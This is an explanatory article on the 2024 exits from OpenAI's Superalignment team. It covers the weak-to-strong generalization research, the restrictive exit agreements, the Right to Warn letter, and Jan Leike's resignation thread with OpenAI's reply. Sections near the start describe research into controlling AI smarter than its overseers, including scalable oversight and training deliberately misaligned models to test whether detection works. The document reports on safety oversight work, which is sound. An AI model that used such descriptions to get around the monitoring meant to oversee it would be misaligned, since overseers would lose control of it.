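# The 2024 departures from OpenAI's Superalignment team and what the leavers said about safety

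## The Superalignment team and the order in which people left

The Superalignment team was a research group at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. From July 2023 to May 2024, it studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI dissolved it days after both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced that they were leaving. Several other researchers had left in the months before, including two whom OpenAI fired. Some of those who left later spoke publicly about how they thought OpenAI handled safety, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company later added sworn testimony. Most of what outsiders know about the team's standing inside OpenAI comes from these people, so this section first explains what the team's job was and which of them were on the team.

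Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. OpenAI says it exists to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." William Saunders, who worked on the team until February 2024, quoted this definition to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI beyond AGI, far more capable than any human.

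### What the team was for

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team on July 5. The company aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, and it pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. Later that month, in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike put the target date at mid-2027.

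The reasoning started from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies used to train chatbots at the time. People rate a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever earns high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, which they can't do for a million lines of complicated code written by a superhuman system. OpenAI wrote that its current techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

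OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level "automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work. The team needed a training signal for tasks that people cannot judge. It hoped to get one partly by having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems (scalable oversight), and partly by studying how a model generalizes from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. It would then check the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. Finally, the researchers would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detected them. The plan's reliance on computing power is part of why the 20 percent pledge later became so contentious.

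OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and admitted that it might fail. In a footnote, it said that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community. In another, it explained that the team aimed past AGI because the company was unsure how fast the technology would advance and so chose the harder target.

Sutskever was a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. Leike, who joined in early 2021 according to VentureBeat, was head of alignment. Much of the team came from OpenAI's previous alignment team. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) cites a tweet by Leike saying that most of that earlier team had moved across. Saunders, posting on the forum LessWrong as William S, likewise describes an Alignment team that "eventually became the Superalignment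 team."

The Superalignment team stayed small. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that it had about 25 people when OpenAI disbanded it, not counting the two leaders who had just left. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so roughly 3 percent of its staff worked on the company's "chief basic research bet" on superintelligence alignment.

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it said that existing work elsewhere in the company would cover the safety of current products such as ChatGPT, along with misuse, disinformation and bias. Some of what the leavers later criticised, such as security, was therefore outside their team's remit.

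### Weak-to-strong generalization

Five months after forming, the team published its first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tried to find a way to measure, with existing models, how well humans could supervise a superhuman one. Nobody had a superhuman model, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superintelligence.

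The paper has twelve authors, ten of them primary. The primary authors include Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI fired the following April. The other two authors are Leike and Sutskever. By mid-May 2024, at least a third of the people who wrote the team's main published result had left the company.

The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers and had it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included. They trained the large model on those flawed labels. Then they trained the large model separately on correct answers, to see what it could do at its best. Their measure was the share of the gap that the flawed labels managed to close:

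performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the small supervisor scores 60 percent, the large model at its best scores 80, and the large model trained on the supervisor's flawed labels scores 70, then the large model has recovered half the gap between the first two scores. It would recover none of the gap if it merely copied its supervisor, which is what it is trained to do. The researchers hoped that a large model already has the relevant knowledge from its initial training, so that even a poor supervisor can bring it out.

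This more or less worked on 22 standard language-classification datasets. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the gap. The researchers also added a term to the training objective (the "auxiliary confidence loss") that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25 percent to the headline figure of nearly 80 percent. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's plain-language summary, places the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

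Results were worse on chess puzzles. With the smallest supervisors, the students recovered almost none of the performance gap, and larger students recovered a smaller share than smaller ones. Training in steps, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one, improved the chess results but helped little on the language tasks.

The third test was reward modelling, where the students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. A reward model is the part of RLHF that predicts which of several answers a person would prefer, and the researchers used OpenAI's own ChatGPT data for it. This result matters more than the 80 percent result for judging how close the team was to its goal, because this test was the closest of the three to how the company actually aligned its products. The confidence loss did not work there. Burns and colleagues acknowledged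 the limits of their methods, which they offered as proofs of concept, and wrote that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

They also found that when the gap between the two models was wide, the student often improved at first and then got worse before it had gone through the training data once, because it had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have helped, but finding that moment requires the correct answers, which nobody will have for a superhuman system. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), finds similar limits. The supervisor has to be fairly good to begin with, and too much training on its labels does harm.

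The researchers named two weaknesses in the analogy. A future model may know human habits so well that it imitates human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, whereas no such text exists for superhuman ones. OpenAI released code with the paper, which let other researchers run the experiment themselves, and launched a $10 million grants programme for outside work on aligning superhuman AI. Aschenbrenner's blog, For Our Posterity, lists the paper as an oral presentation at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

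### The November 2023 board crisis

A month before the paper appeared, the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. According to Lawfare's summary, the board did not trust Altman to share safety-relevant information candidly. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and, according to Kahn, told Altman himself. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship*, 738 of 770 employees signed a letter asking for Altman's return. Sutskever, by then apologetic, signed too. An early copy with 702 signatures lacks those of Leike, Saunders and Aschenbrenner, though any of them may have signed later. Altman was back within five days, and Sutskever and several other directors left the board. Altman regained a board seat in March 2024, after an investigation had cleared him, according to The Information's *OpenAI Researchers,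 Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (2024). Sutskever formally kept his job, but Kahn's sources say that he never returned to work and had no part in directing the Superalignment team after Thanksgiving, contrary to reports that he was still leading it remotely.

### Who left, and when

Seven names recur in the coverage of that spring.

| Date in 2024 | Person | Role | On the Superalignment team at the time? | How it ended |
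|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 15 | William Saunders | Researcher, managing a group of four | Yes | Resigned |
| April (public by April 12) | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher | Yes | OpenAI fired him, alleging leaks |
| April (public by April 12) | Pavel Izmailov | Researcher on reasoning | Probably not; an earlier member | OpenAI fired him, alleging leaks |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | No | Resigned |
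| By mid-May | Cullen O'Keefe | Member of the governance team | No | Resigned |
| May 14 | Ilya Sutskever | Cofounder, chief scientist, co-leader of the team | Yes, at least formally | Resigned |
| May 14 (last day May 16) | Jan Leike | Head of alignment, co-leader of the team | Yes | Resigned |

The Decoder, summarising a report by the news site Vox, lists the same seven people as AI safety employees who had left since November. That is a fair count of the people who worried about advanced AI, but it overstates the Superalignment team's losses. Only four of the seven were on the team when they left, and Sutskever had apparently been absent for half a year.

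Kokotajlo is the person most often mistaken for a member of the Superalignment team. Time reports that he joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, Lawfare places him and O'Keefe on the company's AI governance team, and Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* dates his resignation to April. He left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. His testimony is about the company, and he did not work on the team whose treatment is in dispute.

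It is less clear whether Izmailov was still on the Superalignment team when OpenAI fired him. The Information, which broke the news of the firings, described him as working on reasoning after some time on the safety team, and Hemmadi (2024) also called him a reasoning researcher in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks*. OpenAI's own pages from that February conflict. Announcing a talk on the weak-to-strong paper, OpenAI (2024) listed him as working on reasoning and "previously" on Superalignment. A few days later, the company posted a recording of the talk (2024) with a first-person biography that still had him on the team. The biography looks like older text that nobody had updated, so he had most likely changed teams by late February, some weeks before the firing.

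Some accounts also make the departures look more sudden than they were. *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduces a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said that Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders had all left "over the last week or so." Saunders says he resigned three months earlier, before the firings and before Altman rejoined the board.

Fortune published two conflicting dates for Leike's resignation. Hetzner reports that Leike posted "I resigned" on Tuesday, May 14, immediately after Sutskever's announcement. Kahn, writing six days after Hetzner, says Leike announced the resignation on Friday, two days after Sutskever's departure. Hetzner is right, because that article is time-stamped 8:43 on Wednesday morning, two days before the Friday Kahn gives. Business Insider's *Sam Altman gracefully thanked his OpenAI cofounder who quit* (2024) also places the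 post on Tuesday night, hours after Sutskever's. Kahn's dates don't quite fit each other, since Friday came three days after Sutskever's announcement. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* gives a third date, May 15, probably because a late Tuesday post in California falls on Wednesday on the East Coast.

On Friday, May 17, Leike published a thread explaining his resignation, and Kahn seems to have confused the thread with the resignation itself. The confusion may have begun that same day, when Fortune (2024), covering the thread, wrote that the resignation came "just a couple of days after" Sutskever's. Leike's thread opens by calling the day before, May 16, his last at the company. From Tuesday night until he published the thread, his only explanation had been "I resigned."

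## The exit agreements that limited what leavers could say

Leike's "I resigned" was unusually terse, but hardly anyone else who had left OpenAI was talking either. Vox published a likely reason on May 17, the day of Leike's thread. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described the exit agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It had a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them from criticising the company, with no end date. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity, the share in the company that they had already earned. For many of them it was probably worth millions of dollars. Five days later Vox published the documents, which largely support Piper's account.

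### What a leaver had to sign

Departing staff received a separation letter and a release of claims. In the letter, OpenAI (2024) told them that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested equity, which the company calls units. Jason Kwon, listed as general counsel, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, signed the letter. The release had a signature line for Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer.

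A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue. This one included that promise and went a good deal further. The employee also agreed:

- not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI, its officers, staff or investors to any third party, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation";
- to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family;
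- to pay damages and legal fees, and give back the equity, if OpenAI established a breach;
- to take disputes to private arbitration instead of a court.

In return, the employee kept only the equity that had already vested. A signer who breached the agreement, even years later, could still lose all of it.

The non-disparagement clause has no exception for true statements. It does let people give information to government agencies, so a leaver could take a complaint to a regulator but not to a newspaper. Piper's summary says the agreement forbids former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. This is slightly broader than the wording, since one could argue that measured, factual criticism isn't calculated to harm anyone's reputation. Beth Barnes, who signed and later went on to METR, a group that evaluates AI models, read it that way. Barnes's account, reproduced in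 the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, adds that a lawyer later thought the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, though few people would want to risk millions of dollars on that.

Piper also reported that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. The text makes only its "terms" and the settlement amount confidential, but at least one former employee took the stricter view. Jeremy Schlatter, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and signed an earlier version with no equity at stake, wrote to the company for permission before mentioning the clause, even though OpenAI had already released him from it.

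Another term forbade interfering with OpenAI's relationships with employees, investors and suppliers. The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) at first read this as a ban on anything that might harm the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that it only barred people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships, and the post's writers conceded that he might be right.

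### Seven days to decide

The separation letter allowed employees 60 days to sign, but the release became void if they didn't sign within seven. Vox reported on May 22 that OpenAI held people to the shorter deadline. One employee asked for another week to review the papers, and a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days." Another asked for two more weeks and was told by email that not signing "could impact your equity" and that "we're just doing things by the book." Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual."

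A third leaver refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped the threat to cancel his equity but told him he would not be able to sell it. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could sell only in tender offers, which are occasional sales that the company organises, so anyone excluded from all of them could not turn their equity into money.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who resigned in April, is the best-known person to have turned the agreement down. In a June 4 statement, which Zvi reproduces in full, Kokotajlo said the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI made clear that he would lose his vested equity after 60 days unless he signed. He estimated that the equity made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, but he and his wife decided that being able to speak up later mattered more. He told OpenAI that he couldn't sign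 because he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted this.

Kokotajlo said at the time that he wasn't sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, but he kept the right to criticise OpenAI without revealing its secrets.

Kokotajlo seems to have got the equity back. According to Zvi, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who represented Kokotajlo without charge, wrote that OpenAI restored it. The 60 days had probably not run out when OpenAI changed course on May 23, since 60 days from any date in April ends after that. This would explain how Kokotajlo could give up his equity while OpenAI truthfully said it had never cancelled anyone's.

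### Altman's reply and the evidence against it

OpenAI first responded after Piper's article appeared. A spokesperson said the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources understood this as a change of policy. The spokesperson replied "This statement reflects reality" when asked whether it was.

On May 18, Altman posted an apology. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but acknowledged that the exit documents had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation." He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." In a message to staff leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago." That puts the discovery in April, around the time Kokotajlo refused to sign, though Kwon did not connect the two.

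Nobody has produced a case in which OpenAI cancelled vested equity, so the first half of Altman's reply stands. But a threat to cancel equity can work without being carried out. As the LessWrong post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* objected, what matters is whether OpenAI made that threat, and the separation letter and the emails leave no doubt that it did.

The second half is harder to believe. OpenAI's power to cancel equity came from the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the founding contract of the company that holds the employees' equity. Under section 7.5(c), the units of a leaver who does not sign a general release within 60 days "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero." Other sections let OpenAI decide who may take part in tender offers and let it buy out a former employee at fair market value at any time. The contract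 is dated April 10, 2023, and Altman's name appears three times on the signature page.

Altman's apology was about the cancellation of equity, and he had signed the contract that provided for it. Either he signed it without realising what it provided, or the apology was false. The signatures don't prove that he had read section 7.5(c), which is on page 51 of a dense contract, and chief executives sign many documents. They also don't show that he knew about the non-disparagement clause, because the section requires only a release of claims and the clause is in a different document with Lightcap's name on it. Kwon's position is more awkward, because the condition appears in one plain sentence of the letter he signed. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the contract without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologised for the distress to former staff but did not answer the question.

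*12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic. Markov wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge" of the agreements. According to The Decoder, Markov concluded this because Altman first denied knowing about the agreements and documents with his signature then surfaced. The declaration is thus an insider's interpretation of evidence Vox had already published, and adds little to it. Markov had a financial reason to keep quiet, since much of his savings was in OpenAI equity. OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation. The judge refused to accept the brief that included the declaration, because the brief made factual assertions and didn't help with the legal questions before the court.

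### The release of May 23

On May 23, OpenAI wrote to its former employees. CNBC (2024), which saw the memo, reported that the company promised not to cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed, and not to enforce the non-disparagement terms. OpenAI also said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson told CNBC.

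The release did not cover everyone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it reached "a majority" of past employees, because OpenAI made an exception for mutual non-disparagement clauses, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Piper, in a comment that Zvi quotes, names Sutskever as one of the people with a mutual clause. She was otherwise confident that OpenAI had withdrawn the contract widely. About half a dozen former employees told her that they had been released, and apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and hadn't received the email.

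The emails also differed in wording. OpenAI told Schlatter it was "releasing" him from the clause. Saunders quoted weaker language, that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Barnes pointed out that the original contract required a document signed by both sides for any change, which left the legal force of an email unclear.

Some leavers still worried about their equity. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price," but that statement didn't guarantee how much they could sell. CNBC later reported, in a story also quoted by Zvi, that in at least two tender offers OpenAI had capped sales at $2 million for former employees and $10 million for current ones.

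The release left the leavers' confidentiality obligations in place, which may have mattered more for people who had worked on unreleased systems. Barnes thought confidentiality held back criticism more than non-disparagement did, because it covers anything a person saw inside the company. She also mentioned the informal power AI companies have over a critic's career and colleagues, and many researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts.

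### Who spoke before the release and who spoke after

| Witness | Position on the exit agreement | First substantive public criticism | Timing against the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Refused to sign | By April 18, in one sentence; in full on June 4 | Five weeks before |
| Leike | Unclear | May 17 | Six days before |
| Saunders | Would not discuss his departure before the release | June 4, in an open letter | Twelve days after |
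| Aschenbrenner | Refused to sign | Early June, in a podcast interview | Up to two weeks after |
| Sutskever | Had a mutual clause, according to Piper | None before his later sworn testimony | Not covered |

Saunders is the only one of the five whose public criticism clearly fits the timing of the release. He left in February, answered "no comment" when people on LessWrong asked why, and began to criticise OpenAI publicly less than two weeks after the company lifted the restriction. His interviews and Senate testimony followed. Aschenbrenner also spoke in June, but he had turned down the exit papers and the equity that came with them, so the release probably made little difference to him. Leike spoke before the release, only a day after leaving, when he may not have signed anything yet.

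In his farewell message, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial." Because he had a mutual non-disparagement clause, the message is weak evidence that he was content with how the company handled safety, and his silence afterwards is equally weak evidence that he wasn't.

Kahn's report in Fortune on the computing pledge relied on unnamed sources and came out on May 21, two days before the release. At that point, former employees who had signed could still lose their equity for criticising OpenAI, and current employees could lose their jobs, so either group would have had reason to stay anonymous.

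### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising these risks with anyone but the companies themselves. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

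1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a qualified independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

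Eleven of the thirteen signers were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees gave their names: Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Two other former employees and all four current ones signed anonymously. The other two signers were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

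Saunders signed the letter, but Leike, Sutskever, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov are not among the named signers. The letter never mentions the Superalignment team and describes no incident at OpenAI. Nanda said that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and had signed partly to make clear that the demand wasn't aimed at OpenAI alone. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* repeats Kokotajlo's blunter remark to the New York Times that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing" to be the first to build AGI.

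Most of the argument was about the fourth principle. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblowers need some protection but thought this version would let safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgement, which could be dangerous. He warned that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, saying that colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a launch. Hilton argued for the principle on the grounds that an employee who sees a company break one of its own safety commitments can complain only to that company. The letter partly addresses Achiam's objection, since its signers accept that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Zvi, who collected these exchanges, supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too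 far. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial."

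## Jan Leike's resignation thread and OpenAI's reply

Leike was the only one of the Superalignment team's two leaders to criticise OpenAI when he left. He posted his criticism in a thread on X on Friday, May 17, 2024, the day after his last day at work, and OpenAI's leaders replied over the weekend. Journalists have quoted a few phrases from the thread so often, especially the one about "shiny products", that it now sounds more specific than it is. Most of it is judgement or advice, and only a few sentences describe events inside the company.

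### The thread from start to finish

Leike began by noting that he had been head of alignment, leader of the Superalignment team and an executive at OpenAI, where he had spent about three years. He listed his team's work, starting with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT and by his account the first large language model trained with RLHF. He also mentioned early work on scalable oversight, using AI to explain the inner workings of other AI, and the weak-to-strong research. These are reports of events, but the claim that the team "pioneered" some of this work is his own assessment. He said that more was coming soon, which may refer to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a 2024 paper that he lists on his website. He then thanked his team and praised OpenAI's staff as smart, kind and effective.

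Leike wrote that leaving was one of the hardest things he had ever done, because people urgently need to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than themselves. He said he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world to do that research. He had some basis for comparison, having worked on an early version of RLHF at DeepMind before he joined.

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over "the company's core priorities" for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He didn't say which leaders he had argued with, what he had asked for or how they had answered. Bloomberg reported that Sutskever's departure was the last straw, which fits the few hours between the two announcements, but Leike didn't mention Sutskever in the thread. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* says Leike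 and Sutskever both left after complaining that safety had taken a back seat. Sutskever had made no such complaint in public, and his farewell message expressed confidence in OpenAI.

Leike then named the areas that he thought deserved "much more of our bandwidth" as OpenAI got ready for its next generations of models:

- security
- monitoring
- preparedness (OpenAI's term for work on catastrophic risks from its models)
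- safety
- adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave)
- alignment, including the alignment of superintelligence
- confidentiality
- societal impact

In this post, Leike makes a judgement and a recommendation. The Decoder took "bandwidth" to mean computing power, but Leike more likely meant attention and staff time, since confidentiality and societal impact need little computing. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) describes the thread as criticism of OpenAI for underinvesting in his team's work, which is too narrow. Alignment was his team's job, but OpenAI had assigned much of the rest of his list to other parts of the company, so the list is hard to dismiss as a manager's plea for a bigger budget. But Leike probably knew less about security or societal impact than about his own research, and he didn't explain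 what was wrong with either.

Leike added that these problems are hard and that he was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there," a forecast about models OpenAI had not yet built.

Leike described how the company treated his team in only one post, the one about computing power. He wrote that for the past few months the team had been "sailing against the wind." It had sometimes struggled for compute, and the research was getting harder and harder to do. He gave no amounts and did not say whether anyone had turned down a request. The Decoder compared this post with OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power and concluded that the company had apparently broken it. Leike never mentioned the promise. A team can run short at times even if its employer is on course to keep a four-year commitment, so his post alone doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its promise. The better evidence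 on that comes from unnamed colleagues.

Leike then called building machines smarter than people "an inherently dangerous endeavor" and said that OpenAI was shouldering an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity. Both are judgements, and OpenAI had little ground to object to the first, since it had set up his team on much the same premise. He followed them with the line that made the headlines, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" in recent years. This is also a judgement, although it is phrased as a fact. Claims about processes can be checked, for example by asking whether OpenAI skipped a review or cut a test short, but Leike gave no example.

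The two complaints also cover different periods. Leike dated the team's difficulties to the past few months and the decline of safety culture to the past years. If both dates are right, the decline had probably begun before OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, ten months before he resigned. The shortage of computing power would then be a late symptom of that decline, and fixing the shortage alone would not have satisfied him.

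The rest of the thread is advice. Leike wrote that OpenAI was long overdue in getting serious about the implications of AGI and "must become a safety-first AGI company." He told its employees to "learn to feel the AGI", an in-house slogan associated with Sutskever that roughly means taking the arrival of AGI seriously. He urged them to act with suitable gravity and said he believed they could "ship" (software jargon for release) the needed cultural change. He did not tell anyone to resign or ask for a pause or government regulation. One OpenAI employee, who posts under the name Roon, endorsed the appeal to staff but explicitly not the rest of the thread.

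### What Leike left out

In the thread, Leike cited no specific decision, figure or document, and he named no one in OpenAI's leadership. Business Insider's headline, *Ex-OpenAI exec calls out Sam Altman for choosing 'shiny products'* (2024), named Altman, but Leike had written only of "OpenAI leadership." On the day of the thread, Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, linked the departures to the November 2023 board crisis. Leike mentioned neither the crisis nor the exit agreement in the thread.

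Leike also did not claim that any model OpenAI had released was unsafe. The company had launched GPT-4o on May 13, the day before he resigned, and some readers guessed that it was one of the "shiny products" he mentioned. Even if they were right, his complaint would be that the product took too much of the company's attention, not that it was dangerous.

Before Leike explained why he had resigned, the software entrepreneur Arthur Breitman thought the default explanation for such departures was a change of culture and priorities that left safety teams without enough staff or chips. Leike's thread fits that explanation better than the idea that OpenAI had built something frightening. Some people had inferred this from his bare "I resigned", but the thread doesn't support it.

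Leike may have had innocent reasons for being vague. Companies tend to treat figures for computing power and details of security weaknesses as confidential, and employees remain bound by confidentiality after they leave. OpenAI had also not yet withdrawn its threat to leavers' equity. Leike may therefore have had examples that he didn't give, but without them outsiders can't test most of what he wrote, and OpenAI could reply without denying anything in particular.

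### The reply by Altman and Brockman

Altman first responded with a short post. He thanked Leike for his contributions to alignment research and safety culture and said he was very sad to see him leave. He agreed with Leike that "we have a lot more to do" and said OpenAI was committed to doing it. He promised a longer post within a couple of days.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published that post on Saturday, May 18, the same day as Altman's apology over the exit documents. It is signed "Sam and Greg." The forum page *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* reproduces both posts. Altman and Brockman wrote that they wanted to explain their overall strategy "in light of the questions his departure has raised", although Leike had made accusations and asked no questions.

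They first made three points about OpenAI's approach:

1. The company had raised awareness of AGI's risks and opportunities. It had shown what larger models could do, called for international governance of AGI before such calls were popular, and helped to pioneer ways of assessing AI systems for catastrophic risks.
2. It had been laying the foundations for safe deployment. Its teams had done a great deal of work to release GPT-4 safely, and had since used what they learned from its deployment to improve the model's behaviour and the monitoring of abuse.
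3. The future would be harder than the past, and safety work had to keep pace with the stakes of each new model. OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework, a policy for assessing catastrophic risks from new models, in 2023 to make this work more systematic.

Altman and Brockman expected users to deal increasingly with systems that combine several models with tools and act on a person's behalf. They thought OpenAI could deliver such systems safely, but only after "an enormous amount of foundational work", including solutions to hard problems such as scalable oversight. They did not yet know when they would reach their safety bar for releases, and they accepted that this might cause delays. Since nobody can imagine every future scenario, they wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "world-class security." They would continue doing safety research "targeting different timescales"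 and working with governments. They concluded that there was no proven playbook for reaching AGI and that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward."

Neowin called the statement a bit long-winded and vague. Its answers look thinner still when set beside what Leike had written.

| Leike's point | What Altman and Brockman wrote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| He had long disagreed with leadership over priorities | Nothing | Passed over |
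| OpenAI should do more to prepare for its next models | Safety work must keep rising; Altman alone: "he's right we have a lot more to do" | Conceded as a need, not as a failing |
| Monitoring and preparedness need more effort | They pointed to better abuse monitoring and the Preparedness Framework | Answered, without saying whether the effort was enough |
| Security needs more effort | OpenAI needs world-class security | Accepted as a goal, with no account of its present state |
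| Alignment needs more effort | They named scalable oversight as an unsolved problem | Partly answered, with no mention of who would work on it |
| His team struggled for compute | Nothing | Passed over |
| Safety culture had fallen behind products | Future releases may have to wait for the safety bar | Answered about the future only |
| OpenAI must put safety first | It needs "harmony of safety and capabilities" | Not accepted in those terms |

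Axios read the passage on release dates as a rebuttal of the charge that OpenAI was rushing products to market. The passage is the closest the statement comes to a rebuttal. It is also the most concrete commitment, because people can later check whether a company held a model back. But Leike's charge was about the preceding years, so someone could accept the promise in full and still agree with him.

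Leike wanted OpenAI to be "safety-first," with safety taking priority when it conflicts with products. Altman and Brockman called for "harmony" between safety and capabilities, which leaves open which gives way when the two can't advance together. Their willingness to delay a release suggests that safety would sometimes take priority. They didn't address the same conflict over computing power, which a delay can't resolve because a chip that is training a product isn't available for alignment research that day.

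Neowin also concluded from the closing paragraph that OpenAI prefers to test safety on actual products as it develops them instead of trying to anticipate a hypothetical future AI. Altman and Brockman did not state this view themselves. Parts of their text support this reading, particularly their praise for lessons from deployment and their remark that nobody can imagine every scenario. But they also promised research on different timescales and singled out scalable oversight, which was central to the Superalignment team's plan.

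The contrast between testing and theory doesn't describe the team's work very well, since its weak-to-strong paper was a set of experiments on existing models. Leike could have agreed with the sentence about empirical understanding. If he and OpenAI's leaders differed on this, it was more likely over how many resources to devote to problems that current products do not yet have.

Altman and Brockman's statement did not mention the Superalignment team, although news of its dissolution had broken the day before. The journalist Timothy Lee, who says he isn't worried about existential risk from AI, asked whether Altman had stopped thinking that AI was dangerous, thought that the team had taken the wrong approach or been poorly managed, or planned to put its resources into a new effort. The statement gave none of these possible explanations for the closure.

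Sam Altman and Greg Brockman did not dispute anything Leike had written. This is weak evidence that he was right, because companies often avoid arguing in public with a senior person who has just left, and OpenAI was already on the defensive that weekend over its exit agreements. Still, Altman was willing to contradict a specific charge when he thought he could. On the same day, he insisted that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but he did not correct what Leike had said about computing power.

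Axios wrote that the departures were at least as likely to be the "last gasp of dissent" over OpenAI's strategy of moving quickly as a sign of a larger divide. The Right to Warn letter, signed mostly by current and former OpenAI employees, came out fifteen days later.

### Leike after OpenAI

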